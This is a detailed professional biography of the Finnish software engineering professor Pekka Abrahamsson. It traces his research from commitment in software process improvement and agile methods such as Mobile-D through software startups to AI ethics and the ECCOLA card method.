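# Pekka Abrahamsson: a professional biography, from agile methods to AI ethics and generative AI

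## Education, university posts and standing in software engineering

Pekka Abrahamsson (born 1972) is a Finnish professor of software engineering at Tampere University. He leads GPT-Lab, a generative AI research group he founded there in 2023, and works mainly from the university centre in Pori, on Finland's west coast. His current Tampere University staff profile, *Pekka Abrahamsson*, gives his background as empirical software engineering and agile methods. Between that early work and his current work on AI, he held posts in Finland, Italy and Norway and also studied software startups and AI ethics.

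Empirical software engineering uses data from real projects, surveys and experiments to study how people build software. Agile methods, such as Extreme Programming and Scrum, are ways of building software in short cycles with frequent feedback. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several steps and using tools with little human direction. Much of Abrahamsson's current research is about how software development changes when agents do a large part of it.

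Abrahamsson studied at the University of Oulu in northern Finland, earning a master's degree in 1998 and a doctorate in 2002. Research.fi's *Abrahamsson Pekka*, his entry in the Finnish national research database, lists a prize for the best master's thesis of 1998 but does not name the awarding body. According to Inforte's *Abrahamsson, Pekka*, a biography from his years in Norway, he once worked as a developer and quality manager at a small Finnish software firm. Quality managers often have to persuade programmers to follow new procedures, and his doctorate dealt with why that often fails.

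### The doctorate: commitment and the adoption of new practices

Software process improvement is the organised effort to change how a company develops software, for instance how it collects requirements or tests code. Such programmes had a poor reputation by the late 1990s. Abrahamsson's thesis, *The role of commitment in software process improvement* (2002), starts from the estimate that nearly two-thirds of them failed or fell short of expectations. This rough estimate came from earlier literature, some of which concerned organisational change in general.

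Practitioners tended to blame a lack of commitment when software process improvement failed, but Abrahamsson complained that hardly anyone in the field had worked out what the word meant. *Commitment to Software Process improvement* (Abrahamsson, 1999) proposed turning the concept into a model and a diagnostic tool. *Rethinking the Concept of Commitment in Software Process Improvement* (Abrahamsson, 2001) treated it more fully, using a definition from organisational psychology in which commitment is a psychological attachment between a person and something else, such as an employer, a project or a goal. It varies in strength and takes three forms, which usually occur mixed together. A developer may want to take part in a testing programme because it seems useful (affective commitment). A manager whose pay depends on the programme needs it to continue (continuance commitment). Someone else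 may feel obliged to go along (normative commitment).

On this definition, making a promise is different from being committed. The Capability Maturity Model, a widely used American standard for judging software organisations, defined a commitment as a pact "freely assumed, visible, and expected to be kept by all parties". Abrahamsson pointed out that software projects often make such pacts, especially about delivery dates, and rarely keep them. A developer who agrees to try a new procedure may still care far more about their current task. "Lack of commitment" therefore explains very little, because people are always committed to something, and it is more useful to find out what they are committed to.

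He then examined two models that consultants had built from their own experience. One took an organisation through eight stages, from first contact with a change to its full acceptance. The other, from Ernst & Young, even prescribed a dose: 10 to 15 hours of involvement a week for three to six months. Abrahamsson identified four mistaken assumptions behind them:

- commitment develops in a fixed causal sequence;
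- managers can control that development;
- there is only one kind of commitment;
- commitment is always a good thing.

His criticism was largely conceptual, and the psychological research he drew on raised problems for every position in the debate, including his own. A large review of studies had found that commitment to an organisation has very little direct influence on performance in most cases. A later review found a positive link between performance and commitment, but the commitment was to an occupation.

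*Commitment Nets in Software Process Improvement* (Abrahamsson, 2002) sets out his own alternative, the "commitment net". In this model, a commitment is a concern together with action that matches it. Someone who claims to care about nature but never acts on it is not committed, while someone handing out environmental leaflets in the rain may be committed or may just need the money. Drivers such as past experience, expected benefits and group pressure produce concerns and actions, and the outcomes of those actions, some of them unintended, alter the drivers. Management has a strategic net, project teams and departments have operational nets, and each individual has a personal one. An improvement programme can last only if the new concern becomes part of the nets of the people who do the work.

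Abrahamsson tried the model on four improvement programmes in two companies, and the article describes two of the programmes in detail. He used action research, in which the researcher helps to bring about a change while studying it. The material included more than 30 interviews and over 1,000 pages of transcripts.

The first company made electronic ticketing systems and wanted to bring user-centred design into its development work. Management supported the idea, and the founder took an active part. The programme opened with a two-week assessment by university researchers, but the staff could not follow their vocabulary. The researchers also failed to notice early on that a consultant had interviewed employees about their work during a reorganisation a year before, and that some of them had then lost their jobs. Being interviewed again made people worry about their own jobs. A course on paper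 prototyping, or sketching a program's screens on paper before writing it, went much better, and the company kept using the technique. Progress depended heavily on a single usability specialist, who was keen enough to visit a bus exhibition during her summer holiday. After fourteen months, the unit that wrote the software had become hostile to the project, and user-centred design was still not part of its daily routine.

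The second company, a unit of a global electronics corporation, wanted to improve module testing, which checks individual pieces of a program. Over twelve months its process department rewrote the instructions, created new roles, surveyed the software designers and tried to pilot new tools. It received 57 survey responses but reported nothing back to the projects. Developers thought the new roles were old ones under different names. An audit found that management had specified a testing tool unsuited to the task, and that the testers had quietly agreed not to use it. At the end of the year, neither management nor the software teams had become concerned with improving module testing, and both thought it was the process department's job.

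Abrahamsson concluded that developers do not naturally commit themselves to process improvement. The ones he interviewed cared about their current task, their deadlines, the quality and efficiency of their work, and their careers. A new practice has to serve one of those concerns and fit into the working day. According to the thesis, costs and benefits may motivate people at the start of a programme, but this motivation weakens if meaningful results do not appear quickly. The activity then tends to die out unless social and psychological motives take over.

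This is a plausible account of how two companies failed to change, and the first case is good evidence that support from the top is not enough. It is weaker as a general theory because Abrahamsson was an expert consultant as well as an observer in both cases, and he drew the contents of the nets from the same material he used to explain the outcomes. The cases also could not show that adopting the practices would have led developers to produce better software. Still, anyone offering a new method, whether a testing tool or a set of ethical guidelines, faces the problem he described. In 2002 he already saw part of an answer in agile methods, because they make improvement part of a team's routine instead of leaving it to a separate department.

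### Academic and research posts

The dates and titles below follow Abrahamsson's Tampere University profile. Research.fi has the same years, but its description still gives Jyväskylä as his current post, though the entry also lists his Tampere affiliation from 2023.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland | Research scientist and senior scientist; research professor from 2005 |
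| 2007–2009 | SINTEF, Norway | Chief scientist (part-time) |
| 2009–2011 | University of Helsinki | Professor of Software Engineering (Software Quality) |
| 2011–2015 | Free University of Bozen-Bolzano, Italy | Professor of Computer Science; vice dean 2011–2012, dean 2012–2015 |
| 2015–2017 | Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), Trondheim | Professor of Computer Science (Software Engineering) |
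| 2017–2022 | University of Jyväskylä, Finland | Professor of Information Systems Science and Software Engineering; head of the information systems discipline 2020–2022 |
| 2023– | Tampere University | Professor of Software Engineering |

Abrahamsson spent his first seven years after the doctorate outside the universities, at VTT and SINTEF, applied research institutes that work closely with companies. During that time he did his main work on agile methods and coordinated large European projects. He also led a working group on agile standardisation at the engineering association IEEE, according to IGI Global's *Pekka Abrahamsson*, a biography from his Helsinki years. He has been a visiting professor at Trento, Innsbruck and Cagliari.

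### The Software Factory, the Raspberry Pi cluster and the makerspaces

At several of these institutions, Abrahamsson helped set up a place where students or researchers could build things. VTT had a laboratory for studying agile development. The best documented of the later facilities is the University of Helsinki's Software Factory, which began operating in January 2010. He signed its announcement, the University of Helsinki's *Official opening of Software Factory on March 4th, 2010 at 13-17* (2010), which argued that software engineering, unlike mature disciplines, had no infrastructure for testing its own techniques systematically. The Factory was meant to provide it. Ten to fifteen students at a time would work in a near-industrial setting and produce a business prototype in seven weeks, while researchers collected data on their work. Funding came through a cloud software project backed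 by Tekes, then Finland's public agency for funding technology.

Abrahamsson led the research, while others ran the teaching and the support for new businesses. He credited Fabian Fagerholm with single-handedly leading the construction of the Factory. The announcement described ambitious plans for a satellite in Madrid, further sites in India, Australia and Canada, and a working global network by the end of the year.

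In Helsinki, at least, the Factory lasted well beyond his time there. In *Designing and Implementing an Environment for Software Start-up Education*, Fagerholm, Hellas and colleagues (2018) counted 26 projects and 178 students between January 2010 and May 2017. Student numbers fell from a high of 45 in 2010 to ten by 2016. Fagerholm (2015), the Factory's coordinator, had earlier written of "a few hundred students" in *Reflections after five years of Software Factory projects*, which is more than the later count supports. The Factory also produced research, as intended, and Fagerholm lists publications on self-organising teams, how newcomers join open-source projects, and Kanban, a method that limits how much work a team has in progress at once.

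Abrahamsson's project in Bolzano was a computing cluster made of 300 Raspberry Pis, the credit-card-sized computers that a British charity developed for teaching programming. In *Affordable and Energy-Efficient Cloud Computing Clusters*, Abrahamsson, Helmer and colleagues (2017) explain that most universities cannot afford the data centres that cloud computing runs on, so students seldom get to use one. Helsinki had recently paid close to a million euros for hardware for a 240-server cluster. A Raspberry Pi was cheap and drew about 3 watts. The team wanted an inexpensive testbed for research and teaching, and a portable data centre for disaster areas and places with poor infrastructure.

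Students did much of the building. Computer science students configured the machines, and two design students devised the racks, which hold each board in a transparent plastic mount. Recycled PC power supplies each ran 24 boards. When the paper was written, this was the largest cluster of its kind; the next largest mentioned in the paper, at Southampton, had 64 boards.

The claim to energy efficiency is less convincing. In a web server test reported in the paper, one Raspberry Pi delivered 17 pages a second at 3 watts, while an ordinary Pentium machine delivered 805 at 45 watts, or about three times as many pages per watt. In a calculation test, an average PC was over 120 times faster than a single board, so three hundred boards provide rather little computing power. But they do provide many separate machines to connect, monitor and repair, which may well matter more for teaching people how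 a data centre works.

The makerspaces, workshops where staff and students can make physical prototypes, are less well documented. Research.fi credits Abrahamsson with makerspaces at Bolzano and NTNU, and with a startup laboratory at Jyväskylä from 2017. A directory entry for the Bolzano workshop, *makerspace*, lists 3D printing, computer-controlled milling and circuit-board production. It names Barbara Russo as director and does not mention Abrahamsson, so the evidence that he helped found it comes from his own professional records.

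### Awards, memberships and claims of rank

In 2007, Abrahamsson received the Nokia Foundation's Recognition Award and an Achievement Award from ITEA, a European programme for industrial software research. The Finnish Academy of Science and Letters made him a member in 2020. He was the first professor of software engineering to join it, a distinction also listed in Stony Brook University's 2021 speaker biography, *Pekka Abrahamsson, PhD*. AI Finland named him AI Researcher of the Year 2025. His Tampere profile also lists the title Software Engineering Professor of the Year 2026, without naming the awarding body.

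His rank among other researchers is harder to check. According to his Tampere University profile, other researchers cite him more than anyone else in Finnish software engineering, and he belongs to the most cited 1% of the field internationally, but the profile has no citation counts, database or date for either claim. The claim about Finland also appears in his Stony Brook biography, which may not be independent evidence because speakers often supply such biographies themselves. An outside source, the academic search service AMiner, ranked him among the 100 most influential scholars in software engineering in 2016.

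Tampere University credits Abrahamsson with 18 books and over 300 scientific publications, with more than 250 co-authors. An independent bibliographic page, *Pekka Abrahamsson* on csauthors.net, lists at least 246 papers from 1999 to 2024, which is consistent with the university's total once books and the two most recent years are included. He has supervised 14 completed doctorates.

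## Research on agile methods and software startups

When Abrahamsson took up agile methods at VTT in 2002, programmers were adopting them much faster than researchers were studying them. Kent Beck had introduced Extreme Programming in 1999. In 2001 a group of practitioners and consultants published the Agile Manifesto, which put working software, cooperation with customers and response to change ahead of documentation, contracts and plans. At least two major conferences attracted so many people that the organisers had to limit attendance. Early reports from industry were mostly positive but contained few hard numbers, and practitioners and consultants had written most of the published work.

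Developers often ignored the established methods. In a 1999 field study, Nandhakumar and Avison called such methods "a necessary fiction to present an image of control" and found that developers improvised much of their work. Agile methods were closer to what developers already did. Abrahamsson thought this helped explain the interest in them, but it was not evidence that they produced better software.

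### The 2002 review and the 2003 comparison

In *Agile software development methods*, a report for VTT, Abrahamsson, Salo and colleagues (2002) attempted what they believed was the first systematic review of the field. They first defined development as agile when it is incremental (small releases in rapid cycles), cooperative (customers and developers in constant contact), straightforward (a method that is easy to learn and modify) and adaptive (able to absorb late changes).

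They then described ten approaches under the same headings, including process, roles, practices and existing research. Extreme Programming is a set of practices for small teams, such as programming in pairs and constantly redesigning the code. Scrum organises a project into 30-day cycles called sprints. The Dynamic Systems Development Method fixes the time and resources first and then adjusts how much the software will do. Crystal is a family of lighter and heavier methods for projects of different sizes. The others were Feature-Driven Development, Adaptive Software Development, Agile Modeling, Pragmatic Programming, the Rational Unified Process and open-source development. The reviewers included the last two even though they did not consider the Rational Unified Process particularly agile, or open source a method in its own right.

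The ten methods had different purposes. Scrum was mainly a way of managing projects and left out the details of integration and acceptance tests, while Extreme Programming had detailed practices but paid less attention to management. Four of the ten were for small teams, preferably of fewer than ten engineers, but the reviewers noted in the VTT report that most software in large organisations comes from bigger or more scattered groups. They also saw no added value in agile methods where a team can specify its requirements in advance. The evidence consisted mainly of success stories. The reviewers thought practitioners needed help choosing a method more than they needed a new one.

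Abrahamsson, Juhani Warsta, Mikko Siponen and Jussi Ronkainen extended the analysis in *New directions on agile methods* (2003), a paper for the International Conference on Software Engineering. They compared the methods on five criteria. The table shows how Extreme Programming was assessed on these criteria in *Agile Software Development Methods: A Comparative Review* (Abrahamsson, Oza and Siponen, 2010), an updated version of the paper with a fuller assessment.

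| Criterion | Question | Extreme Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle coverage | Which stages does the method cover, from the first idea to software in use? | Requirements, design, programming and testing, up to the system test |
| Project management support | Does it help people to plan and run a project? | Partly; planning sessions and small releases supply useful information, but there is no clear management view |
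| Practical guidance | Does it offer concrete instructions or abstract principles? | Concrete practices taken from real projects |
| Fitness for use | Can a team adapt it to its own situation? | Yes, but without guidance on how to do so |
| Empirical evidence | Does research support its claims? | More than for most of the methods, with mixed results |

Even basic terms could be vague. Agile teams write requirements as user stories, which are short statements of what a user needs from a system and why. Beck had described a user story in one book as a name and a short paragraph. In another, he and Martin Fowler called it only an agreement that the customer and developers would talk about a feature.

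Most of the evidence on Extreme Programming concerned individual practices rather than the whole method. One study found that programming in pairs could cut calendar time by up to 40–50%. In another, with 24 professionals, writing tests before code took 16% longer on average but produced better code. A third, with 19 students, found that writing tests first made the work neither faster nor more reliable. A later meta-analysis of 15 studies of pair programming concluded that its effectiveness depended on the programmers' expertise and the difficulty of the task. Scrum's originators claimed, without citing any examples, that thousands of projects had established its practices.

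The 2003 review concluded that the field needed "methodological quality - not method quantity". Most methods lacked adequate support for project management, and none of the developers had explained why their method covered some stages of a project and not others. Many methods still offered universal solutions. Seven years later, the updated review found research support for only four of ten methods. It also raised a problem that better research would not solve. A method that covers every stage in detail becomes too cumbersome to adapt, while one that covers everything briefly is too shallow to use.

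The comparison is useful for finding gaps in the methods, but it rests on published descriptions and the reviewers' judgement. It could not show which method worked best, and some of its verdicts are debatable. For example, the reviewers classed Crystal as a universal prescription because a team must follow the rules of the version it chooses, even though the team chooses that version according to the size and criticality of its project.

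### Mobile-D

Abrahamsson had argued that there were too many methods, but in 2004 he and his colleagues introduced another for mobile applications, because phones had unusual constraints. Outside developers had only recently gained access to them, through platforms such as Symbian and Java, and an application had to work on dozens of models with small screens, little memory and different technical standards. Releasing a game a week before a competitor could also matter a great deal.

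*Mobile-D* (Abrahamsson, Hanhineva and colleagues, 2004) describes a development method for teams of fewer than ten developers who share an office and have less than ten weeks to deliver a working application. The method combines development practices from Extreme Programming, ideas about scaling from Crystal, and coverage of the whole project from the Rational Unified Process.

A Mobile-D project has five phases: set-up, core, core2, stabilize and wrap-up. Each phase has planning days, working days and release days, plus an integration day when several teams build parts of the same product. Mobile-D has nine elements, most of them familiar agile practices, including pair programming, continuous integration (frequently combining everyone's code), metrics and regular improvement of the team's own process. Developers write tests before the code, automate unit tests and check every feature with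 the customer. The method also allows for an off-site customer. Its most distinctive element is the "architecture line", a record of designs that worked in earlier projects and the reasons for them, so that a team in a hurry does not have to start from scratch.

The team tested and refined the method in four projects at a VTT laboratory. Students and professional engineers built mobile extensions to database systems, and all four applications reached real customers within 8 to 10 weeks. The researchers reported that they made steady progress, discovered technical problems early and had few defects. They also found that the work required specialised skills and strict discipline, that testing tools for phones were poor, and that managers and customers struggled to adapt to rapid releases.

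These results show that small teams could deliver on time with Mobile-D, but not that it was better than another method, because the tests had no comparison group and were run by the people who designed it. Tampere University calls Mobile-D the first agile method for mobile application development. *Holistic B2X Mobile Application Development* (2026), a reference model for building mobile applications, still cites it.

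### The European projects and the 70% claim

According to Tampere University, Abrahamsson then coordinated three much larger research programmes: AGILE (with a budget of €22 million), FLEXI (€40 million) and Cloud Software (€56 million). AGILE dealt with embedded software, the programs inside products such as phones, televisions and aircraft equipment. Agile methods had shown promise in business and web applications, but software that depends on particular hardware or needs safety certification is harder to change every few weeks.

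Abrahamsson himself reported the project's results in *Speeding up embedded software development*. An early survey covered 35 projects in the participating organisations. About 60% reported using none of the available agile practices, and about 80% did not know of Scrum. The partners then developed four methods, including Mobile-D, and 12 software tools. Over two and a half years, they ran 68 trials in 17 companies, involving more than 1,800 engineers. The outcome was positive or very positive in 73% of cases, neutral in 21% and negative in 6%.

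The report opens with the claim that agile methods can reduce lead time (the time from starting work to delivery) and costs by up to 70% "in a wide range of different industry sectors". The 70% figure comes from a single trial in which the Finnish security company F-Secure used Mobile-D to develop a mobile firewall service. Abrahamsson gave no baseline and did not explain how the company had measured the savings. One firewall project cannot support a statement about many industries, even if "up to" makes the claim technically defensible.

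Abrahamsson also had a clear stake in the result, since he had coordinated the project, helped to create the method being tested and written the report. The figure may still be correct, but he and his co-authors later criticised Scrum's originators for making large claims without disclosing the data, and the same criticism applies here.

Other results in the report have similar weaknesses. A 17-person team at Philips worked eight times faster than an industry average and did 3.5 times better on defects, but such an average may include very different products and teams. The 73% success rate comes from companies that had joined a project to promote agile development, and Abrahamsson did not say who judged the outcomes or by what standard.

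At Nokia Networks, a small support group let product teams try agile methods without forcing them to. Two of the three business units adopted them as their main approach, and about 70% of developers did not want to return to their old way of working. This fits Abrahamsson's earlier finding that developers keep a new practice when it serves their own concerns, though satisfaction does not measure speed or quality.

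### Software startups and technical debt

A software startup is a young company that develops a software product while still searching for a market and a business model. Abrahamsson's interest in startups followed naturally from his agile work, because a startup needs to change direction quickly and rarely has the resources for an elaborate process. Research on startups was again thin. Paternoster, Giardino and colleagues (2014), with Abrahamsson as the last of five authors, collected and classified the published research in *Software development in startup companies: A systematic mapping study*.

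Abrahamsson and his colleagues reviewed research on software development in startups and found 43 relevant studies. According to *A Systematic Mapping Study and Practitioner Insights on the Use of Software Engineering Practices to Develop MVPs* (2023), only 16 were entirely about that subject, and only nine combined high scientific rigour with relevance. The researchers counted 213 working practices but, as *Software Startup Practices* (2021) points out, did not list them, which limits their value to anyone running a startup. The team's main conclusion was that startups choose practices opportunistically and adapt them to their circumstances. Abrahamsson also founded the international Software Startup Research Network and chaired it from 2015 to 2018.

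The same five researchers then studied 13 startups in six countries for *Software Development in Startup Companies: The Greenfield Startup Model* (Giardino, Paternoster and colleagues, 2016), which covers the period from the first idea to the first open test release. They interviewed founders, speaking to a chief executive or chief technology officer at each company for about an hour on average. All the products were web-based, some with mobile or desktop versions, and 12 of the companies had released their first product within six months.

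The researchers used grounded theory, a method of building an explanation from interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. They labelled statements in the transcripts, grouped the labels and looked for causal links between the groups. After eight interviews they added five companies to develop the theory, and stopped when more interviews seemed unlikely to change it. The final model has seven main categories.

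The model begins with a severe lack of time, people and expertise. Startups respond by building only a few essential functions, giving most aspects of quality a low priority and relying on a small, capable team. They release a rough product early and improve it in response to users; one company deployed new code 5 to 20 times a day. These practices speed up development, which is the centre of the model, but they also leave the company with little documentation, few automated tests and hastily designed code.

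These shortcuts create technical debt, the extra work that a quick solution causes later. While the team and product are small, the debt may hardly matter. If the startup succeeds, it gains users and hires developers who do not know the undocumented details of the code. New features become harder to add, and the team has to spend time on repairs. One company had to do a lot of rewriting because about 5% of its original data structure was wrong.

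The founders did not necessarily regret this. One described rebuilding his product as painful but still thought that postponing it had been the only way. Taking on technical debt can be a reasonable gamble, because a startup whose product fails never has to do the postponed work. This explains the decision better than carelessness does, but a company cannot use the model to determine how much debt is too much.

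The evidence for the later part of the chain is also weaker. Most of the companies were successful, and the sample included no failed startups, so the study could not show whether technical debt had caused any to fail. None of the companies gave the researchers access to project plans or bug records, so the evidence for the slowdown comes from founders' accounts rather than measurements of output. Only nine of the 13 interviewees returned a follow-up questionnaire.

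Giardino and colleagues checked the model against 37 earlier studies. Speed appeared in 29 of them, technical debt in 18 and the slowdown after growth in only 14. They had reviewed this literature before the interviews, so the check was not fully independent. The model best explains how small web companies trade quality for speed, and the team warned that products such as banking services need higher standards from the start. Researchers still cite it. For example, *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026), on early-stage software, cites both the model and the team's other startup research.

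The model did not explain why scarce resources should lead founders to neglect quality. In *The entrepreneurial logic of startup software development*, Nguyen-Duc, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2021) used interviews with 40 startups to look for an explanation. They identified 621 events, grouped them under 32 codes, and sorted the founders' reasoning into two kinds. In causal logic, a founder sets a goal and finds the resources to reach it. In effectual logic, a founder starts with the resources available, considers what can be done with them and risks only what the company can bear to lose.

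Technical debt, customer involvement and early trial versions of a product tended to be associated with effectual logic, while testing was associated with causal logic. The startups either relied mainly on effectual logic or mixed the two. Their use of effectual logic helps to explain why founders may ignore conventional software engineering advice even when they understand it, since that advice assumes a known goal and a plan.

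### Unhappy developers

Abrahamsson also studied how developers experience their work. In *What happens when software developers are (un)happy*, Graziotin, Fagerholm and colleagues (2018) analysed answers from 317 people they contacted through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Respondents recalled times when they felt good or bad while developing software, and described the effects. The team identified 42 consequences of unhappiness and 32 of happiness, affecting developers' mental well-being, the development process and the software.

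These are the consequences developers perceived, so the numbers do not measure how common or how large the effects are. Unhappy people may also blame their mood for problems that caused it. In a related analysis of the same survey, the researchers found over 200 causes of unhappiness, including time pressure and bad code. The startup founders had accepted both in order to move quickly, which suggests that technical debt may make developers unhappy as well as cost money.

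In these studies, Abrahamsson and his co-authors called for evidence in a field that had mostly offered advocacy, although his own 70% claim did not meet that standard. They also wanted methods to fit developers' working conditions. For a startup with two programmers and enough money for a few months, that could mean adopting one or two simple practices and leaving the rest of the method until the company has customers.

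## Bringing AI ethics into software development

By 2018, soon after his move to Jyväskylä, Abrahamsson was publishing on AI ethics, which here means the effort to make developers account for values such as transparency, responsibility and fairness when they build AI systems. Companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing many principles, but a programmer who read that AI should be transparent still had to work out what to build, document or test.

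His main collaborators were Ville Vakkuri and Kai-Kristian Kemell, both still doctoral students in information systems in 2020. Vakkuri is the first author of the group's concept study, its company studies and its main papers on ECCOLA, a card-based method for raising and recording ethical questions during AI development. Kemell, who also worked with Abrahamsson on startups, is second author of the company studies and the ECCOLA papers. Abrahamsson, the professor in the group, is usually the last author, though author order is only a rough guide to who did what. The group also used his earlier commitment net model to analyse interviews and his experience with Mobile-D to design a new method.

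Abrahamsson gave his reasons for the research in a November 2019 talk at Stony Brook University, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Abrahamsson, 2019). He began with news stories about AI failures, including a recruiting tool that Amazon had scrapped because it was biased against women. He argued that software engineers, who build these systems, need "tangible methods" because high-level guidelines do not give them advice they can act on. He does not appear to have published a more personal account of why he changed subjects.

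### The 2018 study of key concepts

The first step was to find out what researchers meant by AI ethics. For *The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vakkuri and Abrahamsson searched five databases and retrieved 1,062 papers. They kept the 83 relevant English-language journal articles that were published in 2012 or later and listed keywords.

Those papers had 324 different keywords, of which only 37 appeared in more than one paper. The most common, apart from the search terms, was "machine ethics", which appeared in 16 papers. Researchers used different terms for the same thing, such as "self-driving cars", "driverless cars" and "autonomous vehicle". Vakkuri and Abrahamsson sorted the recurring keywords into nine categories, such as robotics, law and regulation, and the risks of very advanced AI.

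Bias, fairness and transparency were largely missing, although they were already prominent in books on the subject. The search method may explain this. It covered papers labelled "artificial intelligence", so it could miss work labelled "machine learning", and it left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their research. The two men acknowledged that they had counted keywords without examining how anyone defined them. The study therefore shows roughly which terms the papers used, but contains no evidence about developers.

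### What developers were doing about ethics

The group next interviewed people building AI. *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) set out the group's framework, which used three principles from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. Transparency means being able to understand how a system works and who made which decisions during its development. Accountability concerns who must answer for what the system does, and to whom. Responsibility is a developer's sense of obligation. The group suggested that developers ask themselves whether they would be happy to use their own system.

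The framework left out fairness, which is odd because the Amazon case in Abrahamsson's talk was a failure of fairness. The company studies therefore provide little evidence of how developers dealt with bias.

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports on interviews with six people at five companies, which ranged from fewer than 25 employees to more than 100,000. Most questions were practical, such as whether the company could trace a decision back to the person who made it. All six interviewees agreed that considering ethics was useful to their organisation, but all answered "no" when asked whether their development practices took it into account.

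The researchers analysed the answers with Abrahamsson's commitment net, in which a concern counts as a commitment only if someone acts on it. All five companies were concerned that their developers should be able to understand their systems, but only three had clearly acted on this. An interviewee who worked on medical AI said that strict regulation settled many ethical questions in advance, so the team thought about them even less. Vakkuri and colleagues nevertheless concluded that regulation raises developers' awareness of ethical issues. The interview is better evidence for their other conclusion, that regulation forces developers to deal with these issues.

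A second set of interviews covered three Finnish healthcare projects. One team was building a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, another a speech-based tool to help with diagnosis, and the third an indoor navigation system. The researchers chose healthcare because they expected more attention to ethics there than in other fields. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), which shares its title with the talk, gave the first results. *This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same eight interviews more fully, so the two papers are not separate evidence.

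The title comes from a developer's explanation of why responsibility was not yet an issue. The projects resembled the startups Abrahamsson had studied, with little time, few resources and a prototype to finish. Developers felt responsible for fixing bugs and meeting deadlines, and they usually thought of harm as physical injury. One conceded that the marginalisation tool might misdirect regional funding or lead a school to do something useless, but added, "no one is going to die because of it". The diagnostic tool could affect how doctors identified memory illnesses, yet its developers thought it was enough to stress that the tool only advised the doctor.

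Only the first team fully understood its algorithms. The other two relied partly on components from outside suppliers and did not know how those components worked. None of the three had a plan for unexpected behaviour after release. But ordinary practices such as documentation and version control, which records every change to the code, already made it possible to see who had decided what.

When asked, developers could think of ways their systems might hurt people. The researchers concluded that developers lacked methods to deal with such concerns, and this became their main argument for creating one. However, the interviews also support a simpler explanation. Managers did not devote resources to transparency when it was not a formal requirement, and a new method would not change that by itself. The researchers accepted part of this point and suggested that future laws would create demand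 for methods.

Abrahamsson and his colleagues also argued that ethics matters even in a prototype, because prototypes shape the products that follow and early decisions, such as how a system will learn, can be difficult to reverse. Postponed ethical questions may therefore become more expensive to address, as technical debt does.

### The survey of 211 companies

Interviews with 14 people could not show how common these attitudes were. *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020), published in *IEEE Software*, reports a survey of 249 respondents at 211 software companies. Of these companies, 111 were Finnish and 53 American, and 106 developed AI. The researchers questioned most respondents face to face and bought the American responses from an online survey service.

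The answers suggested that many companies were more confident than they should have been:

- 51% thought that their system could not be misused.
- 48% had a fallback plan for irregular behaviour, while 34% had already had problems with unexpected behaviour.
- 39% skipped the question about liability or did not know the answer.
- 43% said that they could trace decisions to individuals, but the researchers doubted many of these claims after reading the same companies' written answers.
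- 26% of those who answered the question on documentation had little or none.

The group had planned to measure how much better AI companies understood ethics than other software companies did. It found no notable difference, and concluded that companies treated AI as just another feature and that published guidelines had had little effect. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the survey captured only one point in time, and the two guidelines the group considered most important, from IEEE and the European Union, had appeared in their current form only in 2019.

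Vakkuri and colleagues advised companies to treat ethics as a non-functional requirement, meaning a quality the whole system needs, such as security or reliability, and to write it into the user stories that developers work from. They advised against handing ethics over to a committee or a single employee.

More recent research suggests the gap has narrowed but not closed. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies involving practitioners and found meaningful progress but persistent challenges.

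### How ECCOLA works

In 2018, before designing its own method, the group had five student teams use RESOLVEDD, an existing procedure for making ethical decisions in business. Using it made the teams discuss ethics and write down their reasoning, but they found it detached from the rest of their work, and they quickly lost their commitment once it was no longer compulsory. Abrahamsson had described this problem in his thesis.

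The group wanted ECCOLA to fit into a team's existing agile routine, where cards and sticky notes were already familiar. The questions on its cards come mainly from the IEEE and EU guidelines. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020) presented it in *ECCOLA*, a software engineering conference paper, and a longer article with the same title by Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021) describes its development in detail.

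The 21 cards cover eight themes. One card is for analysing the project as a whole and six are about transparency. Safety and security has three cards, as does accountability. Fairness, data, human agency and oversight, and wellbeing have two each. The left half of each card explains why an issue matters, what to do about it and how it might arise in practice. The right half is blank for notes.

Before a project starts, everyone who will use the cards reads them and sorts them into piles for planning, development and, if necessary, a final evaluation. They can leave out irrelevant cards but should write down why. The team then repeats three steps in each development cycle:

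1. **Prepare:** choose the cards that are relevant to the coming work.
2. **Review:** keep them at hand while working, and note on them what the team discussed and did.
3. **Evaluate:** check that the planned actions took place, and revise the selection for the next cycle.

The following example is invented, not taken from the trials. A team is building a tool that ranks job applicants, and in this cycle it will add the screen where recruiters see the ranking. It chooses a transparency card about explaining the system's decisions. A developer points out that the screen would show only a score, so a recruiter could not tell why an applicant came last. The team writes a user story: "As a recruiter, I want to see the main reasons for a score, so that I can correct mistakes." It records the decision on the card, along with its reason for leaving the fairness cards until it chooses the training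 data. At the end of the cycle, it checks whether the screen gives the reasons.

This would be an improvement, but the tool could still be biased. Amazon's tool had learned from past hiring records, in which most hires were men. Explaining such a ranking might help a recruiter notice the bias, but the team would still have to compare the results for men and women and correct the system. ECCOLA can prompt developers to ask whether a system is biased, but they have to work out the answer themselves.

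### Seven versions

The group used action research again, testing each version of the cards and then revising them.

| Version | Who tried it | What the group changed next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 student teams, early 2019 | Added practical examples, cut academic jargon |
| 2 | The same teams | Added an instruction sheet and numbered the cards |
| 3 | The same teams | Replaced a fixed process with a free choice of cards |
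| 4 | Two members of a blockchain project, 2019 | Added space for notes and more material on the people affected |
| 5 | Eight researchers at a conference workshop, late 2019 | Colour-coded the themes, improved the examples |
| 6 | Researchers in workshops and two companies, 2020 | Improved the layout and wording |
| 7 | Three companies | Trials still under way in 2021 |

The students, who were working on ideas for autonomous shipping, found the first versions confusing. The cards used Essence, a notation for describing software methods, so students had to learn the notation as well as ECCOLA. Cards about ethical principles were used by 53% of teams, compared with an average of 75% for the other cards.

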